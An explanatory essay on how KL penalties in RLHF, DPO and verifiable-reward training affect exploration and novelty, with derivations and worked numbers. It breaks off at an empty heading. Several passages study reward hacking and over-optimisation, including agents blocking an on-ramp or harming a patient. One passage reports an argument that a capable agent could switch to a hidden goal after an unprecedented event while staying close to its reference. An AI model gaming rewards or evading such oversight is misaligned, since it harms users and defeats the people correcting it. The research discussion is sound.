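# Preference-based alignment, exploration and novelty: can a model kept close to its reference find new solutions?

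## What does it mean to train a model on preferences while keeping it close to a reference?

Preference-based alignment methods train language models on judgements about which outputs are better. People, or programs standing in for them, compare or score the model's outputs, and training makes the ones judged better more likely. Most of these methods also penalize the model for moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty is mainly meant to stop the model from learning to produce nonsense that scores well under a flawed reward. Researchers disagree about whether it also stops the model from finding solutions that the reference model would practically never have written.

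### From text to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an output gives the probability of the whole output. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over everything it could write. Researchers call the distribution being trained the policy.

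Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example of what comes next, because the institute published every stage of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version that reasons step by step, the team then applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. They also trained a variant by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Even in Olmo 3, the distinction between the base model and the later stages is a little blurry, because a late part of base training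 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts by imitation. The model trains on pairs of prompts and good answers, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses comparisons between answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that many later projects followed. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's base model, on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

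A pair records only which answer won, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games, supplies one. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. A's lead in reward is the logarithm of its odds of winning. To fit a reward model, researchers adjust a neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons, because they depend only on differences between scores. Noise in the comparisons also affects the scores, and Ouyang and colleagues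 found that their labellers agreed only about 73% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a check. A maths answer might score 1 if it matches the known result and 0 otherwise, and a program might score 1 if it passes its tests. These rewards don't depend on anyone's preferences, but the question of how far the policy may drift is the same.

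### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

summed over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. The policy now gives each answer 50% of the time. The "yes" term is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about −0.29, and the "no" term is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.80. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is their sum, 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so Lambert treats the common phrase "KL distance" as a colloquialism in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

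The alignment penalty is normally the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference). It averages over what the policy writes, so it is large when the policy often produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over what the reference writes and is large when the policy rarely or never produces something the reference does. In the example, a policy that always answers "yes" has a reverse KL of only 0.11 nats, because it has only dropped an unusual answer, but its forward KL is infinite. A policy that always gives the unusual answer, "no", has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

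People often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (it allows a model to settle on one cluster of likely outputs) and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn that these labels do not transfer simply to a training objective that combines a KL penalty with a reward. Under such an objective, how many kinds of answer the model still produces depends mostly on the size of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the reference's probabilities.

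Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so training software samples outputs from the policy, computes each one's log probability under the policy and the reference, and averages the difference.

### The objective and its solution

Training now has something to maximise. For a prompt x and an output y, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

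The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward the policy must gain for each nat of departure from the reference. The reference is usually the SFT model, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore measures distance from a model that may already be some distance from the base model.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in full. Fix one prompt, and write the KL term out as an average over the policy's own outputs. The task is then to maximise the average of

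r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, which leaves the average of

log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities in square brackets do not add up to 1 across all outputs. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π_opt. The expression becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

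π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

This formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If "no" earns a reward of 1 in the earlier example and "yes" earns 0, then with β at 0.5 the weight of "no" grows by a factor of about 7.4 and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. Its probability rises to only 12% with β at 5, and to above 99.9% with β at 0.1.

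Because of the multiplication, an output with exactly zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, though language models usually give almost any string some tiny probability. Two outputs with the same reward also keep the same ratio of probabilities they had under the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its benchmark for other training methods.

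The formula describes an ideal case in which the policy can represent any distribution over outputs and the reward of every output counts, even if that output is never sampled. In a real training run, the model learns only from the outputs that are sampled, and training usually stops well before convergence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. A Bradley-Terry comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write the probability that a person prefers one answer to another using only the policy and the reference. This let them train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during fine-tuning. Under ideal conditions DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but basic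 DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs without testing any new answers the policy generates.

According to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, the developers of GLM-5 and the Kimi models removed the KL penalty, and many RLVR recipes for reasoning also omit it. A model trained without the penalty can still stay close to its reference. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that a policy that starts at the base model and trains for a limited time typically ends up near where it began.

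### Exploration, diversity and novelty

Two measurements come up constantly in this debate. Entropy describes how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y).

A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy. The 90/10 reference in the example has 0.33 nats and the 50/50 policy has 0.69, the maximum for two answers. The penalty also contains an entropy term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes the identity that minus the reverse KL equals the policy's entropy plus the average log probability that the reference gives to the policy's outputs. For the 50/50 policy that is 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51, the negative of the earlier figure. So the penalty favours varied outputs, provided they are plausible under the reference.

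Researchers usually compute entropy token by token, which can be misleading because a model may vary its wording while repeating the same idea. On science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The self-distilled models had higher token entropy but solved fewer additional questions when given extra attempts.

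Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing the tests, so by the formula the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts passes is about 39%.

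Plugging an estimated success rate into the simple formula gives a biased answer, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number of samples n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of them would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They also found that the best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, rose with k. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since spread-out guesses are worth more when only one has to be right.

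None of these numbers is enough to determine whether a model has found something new, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from treating exploration, diversity and novelty as the same thing. Exploration happens during training, when the policy tries outputs it does not already favour so that their reward can affect what it learns. A policy might try thousands of odd constructions on a geometry problem, receive no reward for any of them, and end up writing only the textbook proof that the base model already preferred. That policy explored during training, but its final outputs are neither diverse nor novel.

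Diversity is a property of a model's outputs. A base model that writes fifty different poems for the same prompt has diverse outputs, even though it has done no exploration and the poems are, by definition, not novel relative to the model itself.

Novelty means producing a good solution that the base model practically never produces or, in a stronger sense, one that nobody has found before. A model fine-tuned on a single newly published proof until it outputs that proof every time has novelty in the weaker sense, but no exploration or diversity.

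Saying that a model "practically never" produces an output requires a probability threshold. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) defines a model's empirical support as the set of correct outputs whose probability exceeds some small number ε. A proof with a probability of one in a million is possible in principle, but a thousand samples have only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Lee and colleagues also object that the reverse KL penalty, though it stabilises training, ties the policy to the reference and so suppresses other ways of reasoning. The reply starts from the formula for π_opt, in which a large enough reward outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference.

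## Why keep the model close to the reference at all?

With a perfect reward and perfect training, a KL penalty could only lower the score a policy reaches, so using one needs a justification. Some researchers think that resembling the reference is part of being a good language model. Others see the penalty as protection against unreliable rewards, which would make it unnecessary when the reward is reliable. The disagreement matters for discovery because some searches, such as those for proofs, can use a checker that makes far fewer mistakes than a model of human preferences.

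### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without the KL penalty, where the only goal is to maximise average reward. If one output scores higher than all the others, the best policy produces that output every time, since giving any probability to another output lowers the average. If several outputs tie for the highest score, the best policy can divide its probability among them but gives none to the rest.

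They call this distribution collapse and cite reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. Better exploration would not prevent it, because even if the trainer could try every possible string and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would still be the single top-scoring output.

Korbak's favourite example comes from Khalifa and colleagues (2021), who gave a language model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for anything else. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and repeating the word adds no reward. The model still converged on a narrow set of texts that repeated "Paris" as often as possible. This failure is slightly different from the one in the argument above, because the reward did not require the collapse. A policy that wrote varied sentences about Paris would have scored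 just as well. The collapse perhaps happened because raising the probability of "Paris" at every position is an easy way to make sure the word appears somewhere.

With the penalty, the optimum becomes the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, which is used to revise a prior belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

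A simple example of the Bayesian reading is an absolute rule, such as a ban on curse words. The posterior removes every output that breaks the rule and rescales the rest, so the permitted outputs keep their relative probabilities. You can get the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference and discarding any output that contains a curse word, but this is slower. Korbak and colleagues think the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the problem of choosing the distribution you want from the problem of getting a model to produce it, and a project can fail at either.

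They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Reward maximisation without a divergence term degenerates, they say, while methods that minimise a divergence work well even when they aren't reinforcement learning. For example, Generative Distributional Control minimises the forward KL from the target distribution and gets results comparable with KL-penalised training. They conclude that the divergence term accounts for the success of RLHF.

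Later evidence weakens the first half of that argument. Lambert shows the curves from a public run in which the Allen Institute trained OLMo-2-7B, an earlier Olmo model, on verifiable rewards with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. We can't tell from a rising reward whether the outputs stayed varied, but the model plainly did not break down.

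Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory gives little help in choosing β and does not explain why reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments at Anthropic. They claim that the penalty preserves the reference's diversity, but GX-Chen and colleagues have since disputed this for the weak penalties and equal rewards that are common in practice.

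### Do we want a distribution or a best answer?

When Korbak posted the argument on a forum for alignment researchers, several readers accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. One replied that a model usually *should* converge to zero entropy, because if it rates one output as best, it should produce that output, and picking at random among worse ones helps nobody.

The obvious exception is a problem the model can attempt several times. For this case, the commenter proposed changing the reward so that each attempt earns credit for solving the problem given that all the earlier ones failed. A small example suggests why this is attractive. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to a proof works, and the model assigns a 60% probability to the first and 40% to the second. With two attempts and no memory, always trying the first approach succeeds 60% of the time. Choosing randomly,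 with the first approach favoured 60 to 40, raises this to 76%, which is the best any fixed mixture can do. Randomness therefore helps, but a model that remembers its first attempt and switches does better, succeeding every time.

Robert Kirk, then a PhD student working on reinforcement learning at University College London, made a related objection. Collapse onto a bad output is clearly harmful, and it also stalls learning because the policy stops exploring, but collapse onto the best output is not clearly harmful. Kirk argued that if diversity is valuable, it should be an explicit part of the objective. Kirk guessed that people included the KL term as an "optimisation hack", but allowed that it might turn out to have captured what they wanted all along.

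Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of this. They concede that in tasks like translation, one might care only about the single best output. But a full distribution lets you measure the model's uncertainty, and the most likely single output is often poor. Combining many samples, for instance by taking the most common final answer to a maths problem, can do much better. This is a good reason to keep a spread of outputs, but a weaker reason to keep the *reference's* spread, which reflects how often people write things and has no particular connection with how useful those things are.

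Korbak replied that the disagreement is partly philosophical. Closeness to the original distribution may matter only as a means to an end for a system that makes decisions in the world, but resemblance to human text might have value of its own for a conversational oracle that stores human knowledge and reasons with it. Korbak also argued, more practically, that web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values, so it is easier to build a reward model that adjusts this distribution than one that scores arbitrary strings. In Korbak's view, a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly when there is a sensible prior to combine it with.

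Another reader defended closeness for models meant to predict the world. Training on feedback with the penalty produces a conditional version of the original predictor, which makes roughly the predictions the original would make if it learned that the text had some desired property. Moving away from that distribution would make the model a less accurate predictor. This defence applies only to models meant for prediction, not to those trained to find new proofs.

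The reply most relevant to exploration came from the commenter who favoured zero entropy. They still liked the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy down enough for the reward model to keep up. Both reasons apply during training and don't require the finished model to resemble the reference.

Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, doubted that the penalty was necessary for this. Hilton thought that any method that raises reward while controlling how much the policy changes can work when the total amount of optimisation is small. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time, already limits each update. A later forum post on the history of these limits, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, explains that PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so there is little incentive to move the policy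 far in a single update.

Korbak answered that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so one can still see training with them as updating a prior. That seems right for a short run, but a limit on each update is much looser than a limit on the total distance from the reference. If each update could raise an output's probability by at most 20%, fifty updates could still multiply it by about 9,000. A policy with only a per-update limit can therefore end up far from the reference, provided the updates keep increasing its reward.

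There are also methods in between. According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. The controller raised β when the policy's divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence was too small, by at most 2% at each update. β is therefore no longer a fixed exchange rate between reward and divergence from the reference.

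### When the reward is wrong

The main practical reason for the penalty is that the reward can be wrong. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between outputs of earlier models. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly by mistake. As a result, the measured reward keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

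In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested for over-optimization by training two preference models on separate data, training the policy against only one of them, and scoring it with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the preference model not used to train the policy gave lower scores. Lambert, who describes the experiment in a lecture, lists stock phrases, hedging, excessive apologies, flattery and needless refusals as symptoms of over-optimization in early chatbots. In an extreme case, the output was the word "JavaScript" over and over.

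Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

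The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

gain = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first coefficient describes how much early optimisation helps, and the second how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Larger proxies and more comparison data postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

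This is a good case for limiting distance from the reference, but a surprisingly weak one for using a KL penalty to do it. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the policy got a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score didn't measurably improve. Stopping training early would have worked about as well. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings. The gold score also came from a model, with blind spots that real people may not share.

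More recently, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) looked at where reward errors lie by training ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, their scores for the same good answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this spread is a harmless constant offset, so the gap between a good and a bad answer is more informative. The variance of that gap across the models averaged 2.37 for ordinary chat and only 0.09 for reasoning.

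They then showed how such errors can make a model worse than it was before training. In a toy problem with three possible answers, the worst one had the noisiest reward estimate, so it sometimes looked like the best. A policy that ignored the noise ended up below its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that discounted uncertain estimates.

The KL penalty weights changes in an output's probability by how rare the output is under the reference, regardless of how reliable its reward is. For small changes, the penalty is approximately half the sum, over all outputs, of the squared change in probability divided by the reference probability. Moving one percentage point of probability onto an output the reference produces 2% of the time therefore contributes 25 times as much to the penalty as moving it onto one the reference produces half the time. Banerjee and colleagues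 prove that, for small updates and normally distributed reward errors, the safest penalty instead weights changes by the uncertainty of the rewards. They see no universal reason why KL should be the right measure of distance.

This result is a problem for novelty. When a reliable checker confirms a rare but valid proof, the reward has almost no error, yet the KL penalty penalizes the proof as much as equally rare nonsense that a reward model wrongly scored highly. Banerjee and colleagues mention another reason for caution that applies even with a perfect checker. Pretraining and fine-tuning gave the reference many abilities that the reward doesn't test, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference may lose them.

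The penalty doesn't always protect against bad rewards either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the outcome depends on how errors in the reward are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are exponentially rare, relaxing the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains. But huge errors are more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed, and some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

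For example, suppose the reference produces a certain output one time in a million, and that output mistakenly receives a reward of a million. Raising its probability to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence but about 10,000 to the average reward. The policy behaves as before the other 99% of the time, so the penalty is small and the policy's real usefulness hardly changes. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring for ordinary RLHF, but future rewards may behave differently.

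### When the reference is weak

All of this assumes that the reference is worth staying near. If the reference is bad at the task, limiting the model's distance from it also limits improvement. Suppose a model may move at most 1 nat from its reference on a given problem. If the reference solves the problem half the time, the limit allows a policy that always solves it, because that policy is only 0.69 nats away. If the reference solves it 1% of the time, the policy can succeed at most about 36% of the time, however good the reward signal is.

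Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested correcting the reward instead. They used four simulated control tasks in which earlier researchers had shown that a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour. In one, a fleet of autonomous cars is rewarded for the average speed of traffic and learns to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars cannot join. In another, a system that doses insulin saves money but harms the patient's health. The other two involve pandemic lockdowns and a toy world where an agent waters tomatoes.

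Each task came with a mediocre reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The method trains a new policy on the flawed reward, and people judge whether they prefer its behaviour or the reference's. It uses these judgements to learn a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering the score of behaviour that people reject, and then trains again. The comparison exposes errors in the reward, and the new policy does not have to resemble the reference.

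Policies trained on the corrected rewards beat the reference on all four tasks. They also beat policies trained on the flawed reward with a constraint to stay near the reference, even though the researchers used the best-performing of several distance measures for that constraint. The researchers attribute this to the references being too weak for any such constraint to work. Even when they replaced the reference with a randomly initialised policy, the repair method matched or outperformed the alternatives.

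This evidence is limited because the preferences came from a simulation with access to the true reward, each result averages only three training runs, and none of the tasks involves language. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that penalising KL divergence can work well for language models, where the reference is usually good enough. I expect that to depend on the task, though. A model that writes excellent emails may still be a very weak reference for an unsolved problem in mathematics, so the objection to the penalty is strongest when the goal is discovery.

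### An anchor that helped exploration

Anchoring a policy to past behaviour does not always restrict its search. DeepMind used an anchor to keep the search broad in AlphaStar, a system built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, as described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

Good strategies were hard to find because they need thousands of coordinated actions. If a policy that has become competent with ground units starts building aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more games, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. A competent air strategy could be better, but random variation is very unlikely to produce a whole one at once, so the policy never learns it.

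DeepMind's team therefore began by training a player to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked humans. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the policy whenever its action probabilities differed from those of this imitation-trained player. They also sometimes gave the policy a summary of the strategy from a human game, including the order in which the player made buildings and units, and rewarded it for following that strategy. The finished system ranked above 99.8% of players.

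The KL term here did what the forum commenter had in mind by stopping the policy from forgetting styles of play that were losing at the time but might win with more practice. Training also used human data for the imitation-trained starting point and the rewards for following human plans, so we can't tell from the final result how much the KL term contributed by itself. The term helped partly because human players had already found a wide range of workable strategies. An equally strong pull towards a narrow or badly played set of games would have hurt.

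### Why a small KL divergence may still allow new behaviour

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty may not be a dependable safeguard, at least for a very capable agent, because it may not hold the agent to familiar behaviour. Their argument concerns unwanted behaviour, but it applies equally to new behaviour that we would welcome.

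If the reference were an exact copy of a trusted person who would never take some harmful action, it would give that action zero probability, and any policy that gave it any probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. In practice, the reference is a model that learned to *predict* the person from limited data. A good predictor stays uncertain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do.

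Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about the person, with simpler hypotheses getting more weight. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then pursues a quite different goal. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, so past data can't count against it. It starts with less weight because it takes longer to describe, but only modestly less if the event and the goal are both simple.

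The cost of acting on that hypothesis follows in one line. Let w be the weight the predictor gives it. The predictor's probability for any sequence of actions is at least w times the probability under the hypothesis, because the other hypotheses can only add to the total. A policy that behaves exactly as the hypothesis describes therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most

log(1/w).

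If a character has a weight of one in a thousand in the reference, a policy that always acts as that character has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 6.9 nats, however long the sequence is. If the policy instead had to take a hundred separate actions, each with an independent 1% probability under the reference, the divergence would be about 460 nats. A consistent change of character diverges much less because, after a few uncharacteristic actions, the reference assigns a higher probability to more of the same.

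Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly over time. A long-lived agent would therefore keep meeting simple, unprecedented situations in which the penalty constrains it very little.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Real language models only roughly resemble this ideal predictor, and the agent must be capable enough to find and carry out the low-KL plan. The total KL budget must also be large enough to allow that plan, though even 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a thousand tokens. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, but they judged the systems of the time too weak to show the failure in full.

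The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference. An ordinary predictor averages over its hypotheses, but this one would give an action substantial probability only if the trusted person might take it according to every leading hypothesis about them. Otherwise it would ask for help. This would prevent the agent from reaching harmful behaviour through only a small departure from the reference, but it would also make the agent stop and ask in the unfamiliar situations where it might have found something new.

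## How much reward justifies departing from the reference?

A KL penalty discourages unusual outputs without ruling them out. Defenders of the penalty conclude that the reward for a good enough solution will always outweigh the penalty, however rarely the reference model would write that solution. We can check this with the formula for the best policy, which gives exactly how much extra reward a rare output needs.

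### The break-even point

Take two outputs to the same prompt, y1 and y2. Under the best policy, each has its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. Dividing one by the other cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves

log( π_opt(y2) / π_opt(y1) ) = log( π_ref(y2) / π_ref(y1) ) + ( r(y2) − r(y1) ) / β.

If y2 is the rarer output, the first term on the right is negative, and y2 needs a lead in reward to make up for it. The two outputs become equally likely when

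r(y2) − r(y1) = β · ( log π_ref(y1) − log π_ref(y2) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two good answers. The more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference. The rarer answer had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of about −5.95, so the reference produced it about a seventh as often. The rewards differ by 0.25 and the log probabilities by 1.90, so the break-even β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. With β at 0.15, the best policy still produces the more common answer more often, by about 5 to 4. With β at 0.10, it produces the rarer answer more often, by about 9 to 5. The policies they trained also switched which answer they produced more often between those two settings.

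The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. At the low end of the values commonly used, even a small difference in reward can make one output far more likely than another. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001 and two outputs that are equally likely under the reference. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher, it becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

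### The price of a rare solution

Now suppose the reference solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, and all its other outputs earn the same lower reward. For the solution to take half of the policy's probability, its weight after the multiplication must equal their combined weight. That requires a reward gap of about β · log(10^12), or 27.6β.

With β at 0.1, the gap has to be 2.76. A checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives a gap of at most 1, which would raise the solution's probability only to about two in a hundred million. With β at 0.01, a gap of 0.276 is enough, and a reward of 1 would make the policy write the solution practically every time.

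For a 0-or-1 reward, setting the gap to 1 gives a general threshold. The solution takes half of the probability if the reference already writes it with a probability of about

exp(−1/β).

| β | KL divergence that a reward of 1 offsets | Reference probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | about 12% |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 1 in 485 million |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | about 1 in 10^43 |

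The probability rises sharply around the threshold. For the one-in-a-trillion solution, it is 7% at a gap of 25β and 91% at a gap of 30β.

The relevant probability is the total across all texts that contain the solution. If the reference gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of 90%, the probability of that exact text is about 10^-46, even though the reference may write some version of the same proof half the time. The best policy multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded versions by the same factor, so the reward needed depends on how rare the idea is, not on how rare a particular wording is.

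This calculation gives defenders of the KL penalty a strong case when β is small. The reward a solution needs grows with the logarithm of its rarity under the reference, so making it a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9β. But training can't reinforce a solution that is never sampled, however little reward it needs.

### Where more reward doesn't help

An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero for any finite reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states the converse: if the reference gives every output nonzero probability, the best policy does too. The paper presents this as a guarantee against collapse, which seems to overstate it. A policy could satisfy the guarantee while giving every output but one a probability of 10^-40, too low for any of them to appear in practice.

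The other limit matters more in practice. When two outputs earn the same reward, the reward term in their log-ratio is zero, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference. Suppose the reference writes a familiar proof 1% of the time and an unfamiliar one once in a hundred million attempts, and a checker gives both a reward of 1. The familiar proof is then a million times as likely at every value of β. Lowering β removes the wrong answers, but this raises the unfamiliar proof's probability from 10^-8 to about 10^-6 at most. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that better exploration would not remove this limit, because it is a property of the optimum itself.

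So the defenders' argument works best for problems where every solution is rare. If a routine solution exists, a checker that accepts any valid proof gives an original proof the same reward as the routine one, even if the original is shorter or more general. A reward that also measures those qualities could favor the original. In the example, the unfamiliar proof needs an extra reward of 13.8β to become as likely as the familiar one, which is only 0.14 when β is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that adjusts the rewards of good answers by amounts of this kind.

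These prices apply to reverse KL, the usual penalty. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is instead

β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a policy of this kind can reach outputs that the reference never produces, if they earn the highest reward. Two outputs with equal rewards still keep their relative probabilities.

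Under forward KL, though, a solution's rarity adds almost no penalty. With a 0-or-1 reward and β below 1, the formula gives a very rare correct solution a probability of about 1 − β, whether the reference writes it once in a million attempts or once in a trillion. Forward KL averages over what the reference writes, so the penalty comes from writing the ordinary outputs less often. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, may have accidentally estimated forward KL when its designers meant to use reverse KL. We therefore can't always tell from a published value of β how large the penalty for a rare solution would be.

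### Long outputs

The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over what the policy writes. Small shifts can therefore add up to a large penalty in a long output. Moving a token's probability from 50% to 57%, when there is only one other option, adds about 0.01 nats of divergence. Making that shift at each of 10,000 tokens adds about 100 nats. With β at 0.01, the penalty is then about 1, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer.

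A model can be trained without known answers by rewarding it when its answer agrees with the majority of its own samples. It could exploit this reward by reducing its reasoning to something degenerate that always leads to the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains models this way, proves that if the exploit changes a fixed share of the reasoning tokens, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, so the penalty discourages the exploit more strongly when the reasoning is long.

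An honest new method of reasoning would meet the same obstacle if it differed from the reference on every line, but the penalty for a new idea may be much smaller. Suppose a proof depends on three choices, each of which the reference would make once in 10,000 times, and the rest follows in the ordinary way. Together the three choices add 27.6 nats of divergence, whether the rest of the proof runs to 300 tokens or 30,000. The penalty is therefore smaller for a surprising step followed by familiar working than for reasoning that is unfamiliar throughout.

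### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

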